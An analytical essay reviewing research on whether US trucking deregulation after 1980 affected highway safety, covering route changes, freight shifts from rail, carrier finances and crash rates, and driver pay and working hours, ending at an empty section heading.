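Most early work on the question asked how lower freight rates affected what carriers spent on safety. Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, pointed out that deregulation had also removed restrictions on carriers' routes and changed the total distance they drove. The effect on safety depends on all three changes. The idea, though not their actual model, fits in one line:

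crashes = M × [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

Here M is total truck mileage, s is the share of it on interstate highways, a is the crash rate on interstates, and b is the higher crash rate on other roads. If lower freight rates lead carriers to spend less on safety, a and b both rise. If carriers can choose their own routes, s rises. M could rise or fall, because cheaper trucking attracts more freight but carriers no longer have to make detours or drive home empty.

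The overall fatal crash rate can fall even when carriers become less careful, if trucks do more of their driving on interstates, which are safer than other roads. The number of fatal crashes can rise at the same time if total mileage grows. For example, suppose trucks drive 100 million miles, 40 percent of them on interstates, with 2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on interstates and 5 on other roads. That makes 3.8 fatal crashes. Now suppose carriers cut safety spending and both crash rates rise by 5 percent, while the interstate share rises to 50 percent. The overall rate falls to about 3.7 per 100 million miles. If mileage also grows by 5 percent, the number of fatal crashes rises to almost 3.9.

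Traynor and McCarthy estimated their model with accident data and concluded that deregulation had not made highways less safe and may have made them safer. Traynor's doctoral thesis, *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety*, reached the more definite conclusion that the Act made trucks safer relative to other vehicles. Comparing trucks with other vehicles is a sensible way to account for improvements that helped all traffic, but the result is hard to reconcile with the national figures for 1980 to 1985, in which trucks fell behind other vehicles.

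Geography may be part of the explanation. In *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety*, Alexander wrote that Traynor's evidence came from California and questioned whether it applied to the rest of the country. Some people believed that it didn't. Brock Adams, a former Secretary of Transportation, claimed that truck accidents had increased since 1980 because carriers were spending less on safety.

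To test the effect nationally, Alexander pooled state data on accident, death and injury rates. Pooling makes it possible to control for permanent differences between states, which national totals alone do not allow. Alexander also wanted to account for differences in speed limit enforcement and vehicle inspections, since drivers under pressure might drive faster and for longer. But the Act applied to interstate trucking in every state at once, so comparing states does not separate its effect from that of a recession or any other nationwide change at the time.

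Alexander doubted the common claim that owner-operators, drivers who own their trucks and work under contract, cut spending on safety, because their future profits depend on safe and punctual deliveries. This argument is reasonable for a healthy business but less convincing for one close to bankruptcy.

Alexander also suggested that deregulation could have raised safety spending. Firms have to either pay drivers more for dangerous work or make the work safer. When wages fell after 1980, firms may have made up for the lower pay by hiring more drivers and giving them better training or equipment.

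The death figures partly fit this idea. Between 1980 and 1985, deaths of truck occupants per truck mile fell by 32 percent, while deaths of passenger vehicle occupants in truck crashes fell by only 8 percent. A firm trying to keep its drivers happy would protect the people in the cab first. But sturdier cabs or wider use of seat belts by truckers would also produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, safety improved much less for people in cars than the overall death rate suggests.

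Traynor and McCarthy (1993), in *Economic-Regulation and Highway Safety in the Trucking Industry*, returned to the subject using limited dependent variable analysis, which handles outcomes that can take only certain values, such as whether a crash killed anyone. They noted that many states had recently loosened their own controls on in-state trucking, which is another reason 1980 does not cleanly separate regulated from deregulated trucking.

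*Comments on Deregulation and Safety* (Jovanis 2012) later covered a much longer period. It modeled the number of fatal truck crashes in each of 32 years, allowing for truck mileage and the state of the economy. The coefficient on deregulation was −0.074 (standard error 0.043), or about 7 percent fewer fatal crashes than otherwise expected. The estimate is not statistically significant, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 percent fewer crashes to 1 percent more.

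The model also helps explain the sudden improvement between 1979 and 1982. With mileage held constant, each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 3 percent fewer fatal truck crashes. Unemployment rose by roughly four points over those years, which by this estimate would reduce fatal crashes by 12 percent, a large part of the early decline. Deregulation did not cause that part of the decline unless the Act caused the recession.

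Jovanis called the model crude, with good reason, and thought researchers should study deregulation at the level of the firm. The variable with the closest statistical relationship to truck crashes was the amount of freight that traveled by air. Air freight prevents few if any truck crashes, so it is probably a proxy for safer cars and other things that changed steadily over the period. With only 32 observations, using a different proxy might well have changed the estimate for deregulation.

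A 2006 meta-analysis pooled earlier evaluations of deregulation separately for each kind of transport. Together, the road evaluations, which came from several countries, showed no statistically significant change in safety after deregulation. Airline deregulation in the United States did not appear to affect air safety. Railroads became safer after deregulation in Britain and the United States, though deregulation was not necessarily the reason.

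These results disagree about whether deregulation helped, but the studies measured different things. Traynor compared trucks with other vehicles, Jovanis counted crashes nationwide, and the meta-analysis averaged results from countries with different roads and reforms. A modest benefit in California could easily disappear in an international average. None of the estimates points to harm, although an effect of a few percent in either direction would be hard to detect with data like these.

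Participants at the Northwestern conference had reached a similar conclusion in 1987. Moses and Savage write that the participants generally agreed that deregulation had not increased the fatality rate, and that no one had found objective evidence that it had made highways less safe. Injury and illness rates among trucking employees had not risen either. Some papers found links between firms' circumstances and their safety, but most of the effects were small. The participants concluded that the government should deal with safety problems through safety measures rather than by bringing back economic regulation. Moses and Savage acknowledge that not everyone who attended necessarily agreed. The conclusions were also based on only about five years of data after the Act.

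### Routing rules and the interstate highways

The clearest way deregulation itself made trucking safer was by ending the ICC's routing rules. Moses and Savage say these rules now look "absolutely insane". To run a long route, a carrier often had to combine the rights in two certificates that shared a city, called a gateway. Its trucks then had to pass through that city even if a better road ran directly to the destination.

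Once carriers could choose their own roads, they moved traffic to the interstates, which have lower accident rates than any other part of the network. Head-on collisions are a leading cause of death in truck crashes on undivided rural highways, but they are rare on interstates because the opposite lanes are physically separated. Moses and Savage think more people would probably have died in head-on collisions if trucks had kept using undivided rural highways as much as before.

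They do not say how much traffic moved, but a rough calculation puts some limits on the effect. They cite the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, which found that rural roads other than interstates had 37 percent of truck travel and 54 percent of truck fatalities. A mile on these roads was therefore about twice as deadly as an average mile elsewhere:

(54 ÷ 37) ÷ (46 ÷ 63) ≈ 2.0

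If the share of truck travel on these roads had fallen from 42 percent to 37 percent, the overall death rate would have dropped by about 3.5 percent. Explaining the entire 15 percent decline in the early 1980s would require a starting share of about 62 percent, which is hard to believe. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of each mile that moved to an interstate, because interstates are safer than the average of all the other roads. Some of the traffic would have moved even without deregulation, because the interstate system was still growing.

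Better routes also reduced the mileage needed to move the same freight, a benefit that crash rates per mile do not capture. A truck that no longer has to detour makes a shorter trip, and one that carries freight in both directions eliminates another truck's trip. If mileage and crashes both fall by 5 percent, fewer people die but the crash rate is unchanged.

### Freight that moved from rail to road

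The truck crash rate also does not capture the deaths that result when freight moves from trains to trucks. Trucks kill more people than trains for the same amount of freight, so the shift increases deaths even if neither becomes more dangerous. Because the shift adds both truck crashes and truck miles, the number of crashes per mile can remain unchanged.

Kenneth Boyer, an economist at Michigan State University, raised this problem at the 1987 conference. He examined whether deregulating both industries had moved some types of freight from railroads to trucks. According to Savage, Boyer estimated that this shift caused at least 30 additional deaths a year, and perhaps as many as 230.

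An estimate like this multiplies the amount of freight that switched by the additional deaths for each ton-mile, and both numbers are uncertain. The second is easier to examine with recent figures. Assume, in round numbers, that trucks carry 2 trillion ton-miles a year and railroads 1.5 trillion, and that railroad accidents of all kinds kill 1,000 people a year. With the 5,340 deaths in truck crashes in 2024, this gives:

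- trucks: 5,340 ÷ 2,000 billion ton-miles ≈ 2.7 deaths per billion ton-miles
- railroads: 1,000 ÷ 1,500 billion ton-miles ≈ 0.7 deaths per billion ton-miles

Each billion ton-miles that moves from rail to road would then add about two deaths a year. At that rate, 30 additional deaths correspond to a shift of 15 billion ton-miles, or 1 percent of railroad traffic, and 230 deaths to a shift of 115 billion ton-miles, or nearly 8 percent.

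Average death rates may be the wrong way to estimate the effect of moving freight from railroads to trucks, however. Many large trucks are garbage trucks, dump trucks and local delivery trucks, which do not compete with railroads. IIHS counts 3,098 deaths in 2024 in crashes that involved tractor-trailers. If tractor-trailers carried nearly all of the ton-miles, the rate for trucks would be only about 1.5. On the railroad side, most people who die in accidents are trespassers or are in vehicles at crossings. A railroad that loses a few carloads may still run the same number of trains past them, in which case the switch would prevent almost no railroad deaths.

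Depending on these choices, each billion ton-miles of freight that moves to trucks causes about 0.9 to 2.7 additional deaths. This threefold range does not include uncertainty about how much freight moved. Boyer's highest figure is nearly eight times the lowest, and modest uncertainty about the amount of freight would be enough to produce the rest of that gap.

The amount of freight is hard to estimate because the Staggers Act helped railroads win traffic back. Their share of intercity ton-miles rose from 37 percent in 1975 to about 40 percent by the early 2000s. But almost half of railroad traffic by then was coal, so railroads could have lost manufactured goods to trucks even as their total share rose. Finding the net effect on deaths requires knowing what both industries would have carried under the old rules.

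Savage considers shifts like this huge compared with the safety effects within each industry, and cites airlines as another example. Bylow and Savage estimated that airline deregulation prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year from 1978 to 1988, because cheaper fares led people to fly instead of drive. The comparison is less clear for trucking. Boyer's range is 0.5 to 4 percent of the 5,734 deaths in truck crashes in 1985. Jovanis's best estimate of a 7 percent reduction in fatal crashes would more than offset even the top of that range, but an effect of zero, which is also consistent with the same data, would mean that deregulation caused a small net increase in deaths.

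## Financial distress and crash rates among trucking firms

Most researchers who have compared individual carriers rather than national totals found a modest link between weak finances and worse safety records. In the most detailed study, carriers that were losing money had 27 percent more accidents per mile than the average. But the carriers closest to bankruptcy did not have unusual accident rates, and the most profitable carriers were not the safest. Bad management may cause both the losses and the crashes.

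### Early studies of failing carriers

If the owners of a failing carrier have little left to lose, they would be expected to spend less on safety, and their trucks to crash more often. Garland Chow tested the prediction about spending in a paper for the 1987 Northwestern conference and found that carriers close to bankruptcy did spend relatively less on safety. Moses and Savage point out that this doesn't prove these carriers had more accidents. For example, a shrinking carrier might spend less on repairs because it has sold its oldest trucks.

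Blevins and Chow (1988), in *Truck Safety and Financial Distress*, compared the accident rates, compliance with federal safety rules, and spending of general freight carriers that had gone bankrupt since 1981 with those of highly successful carriers. Comparing extreme groups makes a difference easier to detect but reveals little about ordinary carriers. The researchers also knew which firms had failed, whereas an inspector choosing carriers to visit does not know which ones will fail.

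Bruning estimated in 1987 that a 10 percent improvement in a carrier's return on investment, such as a rise from 10 percent to 11 percent, was associated with a 3 percent decline in its accident rate. The result was statistically significant, but Moses and Savage warn that the work had some statistical deficiencies. The estimate is also hard to apply to carriers that are losing money, which matter most for the bankruptcy argument, because it's unclear what a 10 percent improvement on a negative return would mean.

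A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates in the United States* (1992), used regression to test whether the link between carriers' weak finances and their preventable accidents was stronger in 1985–86, after deregulation, than in 1975–76. The hypothesis was that competition would push financially weak firms into dangerous cost cutting, except where union contracts stopped managers from changing the work rules. The link became stronger at union firms and at firms using owner-operators, but weaker at nonunion firms. The nonunion result fits the hypothesis poorly because managers at those firms had the most freedom to cut corners.

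Truck drivers interviewed for another conference paper tended to agree that economic pressure had led them to adopt less safe practices since 1980. Moses and Savage are wary of this evidence because the drivers had to remember conditions six years earlier and had reason to dislike deregulation, which had lowered their wages. A 1970 survey had reported similar effects of economic pressure, ten years before the Motor Carrier Act.

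### The General Accounting Office study

In 1991 GAO reported to a congressional committee that wanted to know whether economic conditions could predict which carriers would have accidents. If so, the Department of Transportation might use carriers' financial reports as an early warning. GAO matched the reports that larger carriers filed with the ICC to federal safety audits from 1984 to 1986, which recorded each carrier's accidents and mileage over the previous year. It found 537 carriers with financial reports from about two years before the accidents, so the financial results clearly came first.

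GAO calculated 13 financial ratios. For each ratio, it sorted the carriers into five groups of roughly equal size and divided each group's total accidents by its total miles. It pooled carriers because a single small firm's accident rate depends heavily on chance. If a carrier drives 500,000 miles a year, one accident, such as a drunk driver hitting one of its trucks, raises its rate from zero to two accidents per million miles.

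The table below shows the results for two of the profit measures. A high operating ratio means low profits, so both columns run from the least to the most profitable carriers.

| Return on equity | Accidents per million miles | Operating ratio | Accidents per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of 0.3% or more | 1.44 | Above 100% | 1.38 |
| −0.3% to 7% | 1.06 | 98% to 100% | 1.23 |
| 7% to 14% | 0.95 | 96% to 98% | 0.97 |
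| 14% to 26% | 1.10 | 94% to 96% | 0.87 |
| Above 26% | 1.11 | 94% or less | 1.26 |
| All carriers | 1.13 | All carriers | 1.13 |

The 100 carriers with the worst return on equity had 1.44 accidents per million miles, 27 percent above the overall rate, which includes them. Their rate was 36 percent above that of the other 400 carriers, which had about 1.05 accidents per million miles. If these 100 carriers had matched the rate of the other 400, the sample would have had about 560 fewer accidents out of 8,751, or 6 percent.

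GAO found similar results with two other measures of return. The results differed slightly for net profit margin, where carriers near break-even had more accidents per million miles (1.37) than carriers with the largest losses (1.28).

The worst group had more than 2,000 accidents, too many for luck on individual trips to explain a gap of 36 percent. A few large carriers might explain it, because the biggest firms drove about 80 percent of the miles in GAO's matched data and so dominated their groups. The group rates for revenue per mile were erratic, at 1.45, 1.04, 1.32, 0.89 and 1.12 from the lowest revenue to the highest. It's hard to think of a theory of safety that would predict this pattern. GAO did not test whether differences between the financial groups were statistically significant, because the carriers were not a random sample.

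The Department of Transportation objected to a draft of the GAO study, arguing that financial ratios explain little unless researchers separate the different kinds of trucking. GAO's own figures give this objection some support. Carriers hauling full truckloads of general freight had 1.28 accidents per million miles, while carriers combining smaller shipments had 1.02. If the truckload carriers were also losing more money, the type of trucking would account for part of the difference in accident rates between financially weak and strong carriers. GAO clarified its wording but still concluded that finances were a promising predictor of accidents.

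### Why the most profitable carriers were not the safest

Accident rates fell as profits rose, then rose again among the most profitable carriers. GAO had expected a steady decline. The pattern is clearest for the operating ratio, which is expenses as a share of revenue. Carriers that spent 94 cents or less of each dollar they took in had 45 percent more accidents per mile than carriers that spent 94 to 96 cents. For return on equity, the rise is much smaller, and the most profitable carriers had accident rates close to the average.

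GAO suggested that carriers neglect safety when they are short of money or time. A carrier with more freight than it can handle loses a paying load every time it takes a truck off the road for repairs, and it earns more if its drivers speed or skip rest.

Miller, Schwieterman and Bolumole (2018), in *Effects of Motor Carriers' Growth or Contraction on Safety*, found a similar pattern among 1,127 large carriers from 2010 to 2016. Growth harmed driving safety more than vehicle maintenance, while contraction harmed maintenance more. This is consistent with growing carriers being short of time and good drivers, and shrinking carriers being short of money. But carriers can shrink for reasons other than financial trouble, and the study used federal measures of driving and maintenance instead of crash counts.

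The U shape could also arise because neglecting safety temporarily raises profits. A carrier that postpones repairs reports lower expenses this year and may have the resulting accidents later, which GAO's two-year gap would capture.

Accounting may explain some of the pattern too. A carrier that leases its trucks needs little capital, so even a small profit can be a high return on equity. Carriers that relied most on leased trucks and outside drivers had 1.38 accidents per million miles. Accounting explains the result for the operating ratio less easily, because that ratio doesn't depend on how much capital the owners have invested.

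### Carriers close to bankruptcy

GAO concentrated on the seven ratios that had the simplest relationships with accidents. The five that measured profit broadly fit the prediction that financially weak carriers would have the most accidents. The two that measured cash and debt did not fit well, although both should matter a great deal if the threat of bankruptcy makes carriers careless.

One ratio GAO examined compared a carrier's cash flow with the debts it had to pay soon. Carriers with the lowest ratios had 1.03 accidents per million miles, and those with the highest had 1.26. This is the opposite of what would be expected if carriers short of cash skipped repairs. GAO had no explanation, but thought the ratio might reflect differences in how carriers operated.

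Accident rates did not rise consistently with the ratio of long-term debt to equity. Carriers with no long-term debt had 0.78 accidents per million miles, by far the lowest rate of any group in the study. Among carriers with debt, however, those with the least had a rate of 1.28 and those with the most 1.10. If debt made owners reckless, the most indebted carriers should have had the highest rate.

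GAO also grouped carriers by a score designed to predict trucking bankruptcies, which combined five ratios covering cash flow, profits, debts and other assets. From the carriers most likely to fail to those least likely, the accident rates were 1.08, 1.14, 1.14, 1.16 and 1.09, so the carriers closest to bankruptcy had a slightly lower rate than average. GAO reported this in an appendix, but it is the study's most direct test of the argument that carriers near bankruptcy have more accidents, and the results did not support that argument.

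Low profits predicted accidents, but a shortage of cash and a high risk of bankruptcy did not. The weakest carriers may have closed before the auditors arrived, or lenders may have been watching them closely. The pattern seems easier to explain, though, if low profits were partly a sign of something else, such as poor management or a difficult kind of freight.

The link between finances and safety may be different for small carriers. Rodriguez, Rocha and Belzer (2004) found in *The Effects of Trucking Firm Financial Performance on Driver Safety* that small firms with high liquidity (plenty of cash or assets they could quickly sell) tended to have better safety records. A small carrier has fewer ways to borrow, so a cash shortage may affect its trucks sooner. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged that their data were limited in many ways.

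### Safety ratings and crash records

Corsi, Barnard and Gibney (2002) used newer data in *Motor Carrier Industry Profile*, matching safety records to annual reports for about 700 carriers, most of them large. Federal investigators had recently reviewed 656 of these carriers and rated each satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory.

The 553 satisfactory carriers had an average operating ratio of 97 percent, while the other 103 averaged 104 percent. Return on assets was 5 percent for the satisfactory carriers and −2 percent for the others.

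The correlation between the operating ratio and a federal score based on crashes was only 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The operating ratio therefore accounted for about 0.1 percent of the variation in crash scores. Return on assets had a correlation of −0.06 with the crash scores, which is in the expected direction but accounts for only 0.4 percent of the variation.

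Dividing the carriers by type of freight made the results less consistent. Among tank truck carriers, the average operating ratio was 97 percent for those with satisfactory ratings and 125 percent for the rest, but the second group had only 21 carriers, so a few very unprofitable firms could have produced its average. Carriers that combined small shipments averaged 98 percent whatever their rating. Higher profitability was associated with lower crash rates among haulers of building materials but higher crash rates among haulers of large machinery. Corsi and colleagues tested many combinations, so some of these results are probably due to chance.

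Finances might predict ratings better than they predict crashes partly because the ratings measure record-keeping as well as safety. In *The Effectiveness of Motor Carrier Safety Audits*, an earlier analysis of federal inspections of trucking companies, Moses and Savage (1992) found that many parts of the inspections were unrelated to firms' safety performance. A carrier short of money may neglect its paperwork before its brakes. The financial data and ratings also came from roughly the same period, so some carriers may have lost business because of a bad rating.

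The low correlation means that the operating ratio is a poor predictor of which individual carriers will crash. Finances could still affect crashes, because a straight-line correlation can miss a U-shaped relationship. Crashes are also rare enough that a dangerous small carrier can easily go a year without one, which weakens the correlation even if carriers losing money are much more dangerous on average.

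*The Relationship between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance* (Britto, Corsi and Grimm, 2010) compared the finances of 657 carriers in one year with their safety in a later year. Its methods included negative binomial regression, which is designed for counts of uncommon events such as crashes. Carriers in a stronger financial position tended to have better safety afterward. This is probably better evidence than the simple correlations because the methods suit the problem better, but it isn't fully independent of them. Corsi worked on both studies, and both combined federal safety data with carriers' annual reports.

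### The freight downturn that began in 2022

The recent slump in freight should be a good test, because it put many carriers under financial pressure without a regulatory change like the one in 1980. Equipment Finance News describes lenders that had lost heavily on repossessed trucks and were giving customers more time to pay. This kept many carriers on the road longer while they struggled to break even, although creditors can sometimes restrain a failing firm instead. If owners with little to lose do become careless, that should have led to more crashes.

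The national figures show no obvious sign that financial distress raises crash rates. Deaths per truck mile peaked in 2021 and 2022 and were lower by 2024, after two years of weak freight demand. This fits GAO's idea that busy carriers are dangerous at least as well as it fits the bankruptcy argument. It is weak evidence for either, since the pandemic also affected how everyone else drove. A proper test would match individual carriers' financial accounts to their crashes before and after 2022.

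In *An examination of the relationship between financial performance and safety factors*, Soro, Haworth and colleagues (2023) surveyed 69 Australian trucking firms and found that good financial performance was associated with policies that promote safety. Like Chow's finding on spending, this result concerns firms' safety efforts, not their crash rates. Bowling Green State University's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* describes a study of intrastate truck drivers in which the safety benefit of higher pay seemed to shrink when carriers were under greater financial pressure.

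### Whether financial trouble causes the crashes

Badly run carriers may both lose money and crash more. According to Savage, in *Empirical Research on Truck Safety*, the carriers with the best safety records were those that logged their crashes and investigated them to decide whether the driver needed discipline or training. Managers who do this probably also watch fuel costs and make sure customers pay. If so, giving a badly managed carrier more money might do very little for its safety.

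Researchers can't easily adjust for the quality of a firm's management because financial accounts don't record it. In 2024 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described a similar problem in research on drivers' pay. A carrier's financial health and its managers' priorities may influence how it pays drivers, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of pay.

Following the same carriers over time helps separate the effects of finances from those of management, which usually changes slowly. Most studies have not done this, but Miller and colleagues mention two exceptions that looked at changes in finances. Hunter and Mangum studied how yearly changes in carriers' revenue per mile and net income affected accident rates in 1976 and 1986. Miller and Saldanha related changes in earnings from 2009 to 2012 to safety from 2010 to 2013. Even these designs can mislead if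 a new manager changes both the finances and the safety program. The ideal case would be a carrier that loses money for reasons unrelated to how it is run, such as the bankruptcy of its largest customer.

Crashes can also cause financial losses. The average carrier in GAO's worst group for return on equity drove about 15 million miles a year. At that group's accident rate, it would have had five or six more accidents a year than a carrier of the same size in the other groups. If it took in $1.40 a mile, its revenue would have been about $21 million a year. If each extra accident cost it $20,000 in uninsured losses, the total would be about half a cent per dollar of revenue. At $100,000 each, it would be nearly three cents, enough to wipe out the profit of many carriers.

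GAO's two-year gap does not fully solve this problem. A carrier with a long-standing safety problem will have crashes and losses in 1982 and more crashes in 1984, even if the losses did not cause the later crashes.

Safety enforcement can also put a carrier out of business. JCB Trucking Enterprises, an Indiana carrier, filed for bankruptcy after FMCSA ordered it to stop operating. According to FreightWaves' *Indiana trucking company files for bankruptcy after FMCSA orders operations halt*, inspectors had ordered 16 percent of the drivers they checked to stop driving, compared with a national average of 5.8 percent. A researcher who only compared bankrupt carriers with healthy ones might count this case as evidence that financial trouble makes trucking dangerous.

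The trade magazine Overdrive reports an analysis by Donald Broughton, who found that many carriers that failed in 2013 had gone through a federal audit and then installed electronic logs. These logs make it harder for drivers to hide excessive hours, and some of the carriers may have been profitable only because their drivers broke the rules. Such a carrier would have been dangerous but looked financially healthy before the audit, which would make the link between poor finances and crashes look weaker than it is.

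Leaving out carriers that closed could also hide part of the effect. A firm that lost money in 1982 and closed in 1983 could not appear in an audit from 1984. If it had been neglecting safety in its last months, GAO's study would have missed the most dangerous period. Britto and colleagues had the same problem, because they could only include carriers that survived long enough to have a later safety record.

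Small carriers are also mostly missing from GAO's data. The ICC required financial reports only from carriers with revenues above $1 million, which by 1988 were 6 percent of the carriers it regulated. GAO's sample also contained no firms that had entered after 1980. Small firms often have too few assets to pay for a serious crash, and Savage reports that the smallest carriers crash about twice as often as the largest. GAO therefore thought it might have underestimated the effect of finances. Adding small firms' accounts might not help much, because many owners take their profits as salary, which makes a healthy firm look unprofitable.

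Some of the link between financial distress and crash rates is probably causal. Carriers near bankruptcy spent less on safety, and weak finances came before poor safety in the studies that measured the two at different times. But poor management and the cost of past crashes can make the effect look larger than it is. Firms missing from the data and rule-breaking that raises profits can also make it look too small. GAO's 36 percent is best treated as the size of a pattern among large carriers in the early 1980s, not as an estimate of what would happen if a healthy carrier started losing money.

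### Why the national crash rate could still fall

Even if financial trouble does cause crashes, the national rate can fall while more carriers get into trouble. Suppose carriers losing money have 36 percent more accidents per mile than others, as in GAO's sample. The overall rate is then

overall rate = b × (1 + 0.36 × d)

Here b is the accident rate of carriers that are not losing money, and d is the share of truck miles driven by carriers that are losing money. If d rises from 10 percent to 30 percent and b stays the same, the overall accident rate rises by about 7 percent. If better vehicles and stricter enforcement cut b by 20 percent over the same years, the overall rate falls by about 14 percent, compared with 20 percent if d had stayed at 10 percent.

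Bruning's estimate also allows a rough calculation of how much falling profits could have raised accident rates. The operating margin of the 20 largest carriers fell by 40 percent between 1980 and 1985. If their return on investment fell by the same proportion, and if the relationship Bruning found is causal and holds for such a large change, their accident rate would have risen by about 12 percent. If profits fell that much throughout the regulated part of trucking, which was about 44 percent of the industry, but not elsewhere, the national accident rate would have risen by about 5 percent.

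An increase of 5 percent would be easy to miss because fatal crashes per truck mile fell by about 15 percent over roughly the same period. The true effect of deregulation on distress may also have been smaller. Some carriers also lost money under the ICC, because it set rates based on the average firm's costs. After 1980, healthier carriers could take over the freight of failing carriers that closed, so failures could rise without much change in the share of miles that struggling carriers drove.

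Enforcement aimed at dangerous carriers can offset an effect of this size. Savage and Moses estimated that carriers lowered their crash rates by 43 percent after federal audits led to enforcement or safety education. GAO suggested using financial data to choose which carriers to monitor more closely, and Moses and Savage thought it might be worth tracking the accident rates of financially troubled firms. The weak correlations found by Corsi and colleagues suggest that a bad financial year is a reason to inspect a carrier, but not enough to conclude that it is unsafe.

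## Driver pay, working hours and crashes

Competition can also affect safety through drivers' pay, even at profitable carriers. Moses and Savage report that real wages in trucking rose by half a percent a year from 1970 to 1980, then fell by 3 percent a year until 1985, or about 14 percent in total. Lower pay could change who takes the job or lead the same people to drive longer and faster. Better-paid drivers seem to crash less, but it is much less clear that raising pay across the industry would prevent many crashes.

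### Who drove for less

Before 1980, carriers could afford generous union contracts because the ICC readily approved higher rates when costs rose. Moses and Savage say managers treated wage demands as a cost they could pass on to shippers. After 1980, a carrier that passed on higher wages risked losing freight to new firms, which tended to hire nonunion drivers for less. Only 9 percent of the long-distance drivers interviewed at Midwestern truck stops in the late 1990s belonged to a union, according to data used in *Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo, 2002). The true share was probably somewhat higher, because union drivers stop at truck stops less often.

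A paper at the 1987 Northwestern conference found that the quality of drivers entering the industry had been falling. Moses and Savage blamed lower wages and the sudden demand for drivers from thousands of new firms. They expected the problem to pass as carriers fired bad drivers and bid wages back up. But in 2002 Belzer and colleagues wrote that real pay in trucking had declined over the previous two decades, so their wage forecast seems to have been wrong.

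Losing experienced drivers would probably make trucking less safe. GAO used the economist Richard Beilock's 1989 survey of about 1,300 truckers serving Florida. Among drivers aged 21 to 39, 135 had been in an accident in the past year for every 1,000 who had not, compared with 82 among drivers aged 50 or older. The pattern by years of experience was almost identical. However, GAO could not adjust for mileage, and younger drivers may simply have driven more.

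High pay can also make the same driver more careful, because a driver who earns more than other jobs would pay has a lot to lose by being fired after a crash. A carrier with protected profits has a similar incentive to avoid ruining its reputation.

### Why pay by the mile rewards speed and long hours

Almost all long-distance drivers who haul full truckloads are paid by the mile or by the load, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). At 30 cents a mile, a driver earns $16.50 an hour at 55 miles per hour and $19.50 at 65. Drivers usually earn nothing for time spent waiting at a loading dock. In Belzer and colleagues' sample of carriers, the average trip was 906 miles and included about 3.6 hours of unpaid work.

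Carriers may set the mileage rate high enough to make up for typical delays. That could make a driver's average hourly pay fair, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to hurry, because the driver would still earn nothing for each additional hour of waiting.

Federal hours-of-service rules limit how far drivers can make up for low pay by working longer. In the 1980s, drivers had to rest for 8 hours after 10 hours of driving. The current rules allow up to 11 hours of driving within 14 hours on duty, and time spent waiting counts toward the 14. A driver who needs to cover 600 miles in a day can do so in 11 hours at an average of 55 miles per hour. If the driver spends 5 of the 14 hours waiting at loading docks, only 9 are left, and the driver must average 67 miles per hour, exceed the limit on hours, record the waiting as time off duty, or give up some of the day's pay. The Fair Labor Standards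 Act, which requires most employers to pay extra for overtime, does not limit these drivers' hours.

Pay by the mile existed before deregulation. When the rate per mile falls, a driver has to drive more miles to earn the same income.

### Low pay and broken rules

GAO tested whether low-paid drivers break the rules more often, using a 1988 survey with more than 25,000 interviews at 21 places nationwide. The drivers hauled the kinds of freight that trucks and railroads compete to carry. GAO looked at company drivers and owner-operators separately.

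About 16 percent of company drivers who earned less than 18.5 cents a mile had received a speeding citation or warning in the previous 90 days, compared with 9 percent of those who earned more. For violations involving the logbooks in which drivers record their hours, the figures were 4 percent and 2 percent. The lower-paid drivers had about twice the odds of either kind of citation, whether they drove many miles a year or few.

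Most violations of the hours rules did not lead to citations. About 31 percent of company drivers expected to drive more than 11 hours on the day of the interview, above the 10-hour limit then in force. The share was 36 percent among those earning less than 17 cents a mile and 28 percent among those earning more than 24.4 cents, a much smaller difference than in citations.

Owner-operators showed no such pattern. Their pay had no relationship with logbook citations, and the groups with the most and the fewest speeding citations were both in the middle of the pay range. GAO could not explain this. GAO measured their pay as gross revenue per mile, which also has to cover the cost of the truck, so it may be a poor measure of what they earned.

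The survey did not record crashes. Only 8 percent of the company drivers earned less than 18.5 cents, and if they had received speeding citations at the same rate as everyone else, total citations would have fallen by only about 5 percent. Low pay may make individual drivers more dangerous but explain little of the speeding on the roads.

Delivery schedules are another source of pressure. Questions about a driver's current trip depend much less on memory than the questions drivers were asked in 1987 about whether conditions had worsened since 1980. From a 1987 survey, Beilock estimated that at least 21 percent of long-distance drivers serving Florida had schedules that required them to speed. In later surveys of drivers hauling produce or driving refrigerated trucks out of the state, 33 to 43 percent had schedules that would have required speeding if they obeyed the hours rules. Because the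 surveys covered different groups of drivers, the higher share doesn't show that schedules became tighter. The surveys also don't show what schedules were like before deregulation.

### Whether higher pay shortens the week

Higher pay per mile gives drivers a reason to work more, because each hour earns more, and a reason to work less, because they reach the income they want sooner. Belzer and colleagues estimated the combined effect from their driver survey:

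| Pay per mile | Estimated hours per week |
| --- | --- |
| 20 cents | 48.9 |
| 25 cents | 60.1 |
| 31.4 cents | 65.1 |
| 37.8 cents | 59.9 |
| 42.1 cents | 50.6 |

Belzer and colleagues say their results demonstrate conclusively that raising pay makes drivers less likely to work more hours. Their estimates support this only for drivers earning more than 31.4 cents a mile. The average driver in the survey they used to study crashes earned 29.5 cents, and a 10 percent raise would have left that driver's hours almost unchanged. By the same estimates, a pay cut would lengthen the working week of a driver earning 42 cents but shorten that of a driver earning 25 cents.

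It is also hard to tell how much pay itself affects hours, because low-paying carriers may require longer weeks. The National Academies note that a later version of this model explained only a small share of the differences in drivers' hours.

There is better evidence that long hours are dangerous. A 2011 study compared the logs of truckload drivers who had crashed with those of drivers who had not. Overall, the risk of a crash did not trend upward until the 11th hour of driving, when it roughly tripled. In another study, which used cameras and sensors in trucks, near-crashes and similar events became more common as drivers' total working time increased, including time spent on work other than driving. Unpaid waiting could therefore be dangerous even if the driver never speeds to make up for it.

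But fatigue doesn't always come from long hours at the wheel. In University of Michigan research cited by Moses and Savage, drivers who had been driving for more than three and a half hours were involved in a smaller share of truck accidents at dawn than at other times of day. Some of those who had been driving for less time may have been tired because they had slept badly or started work in the middle of the night.

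### The raise at J.B. Hunt

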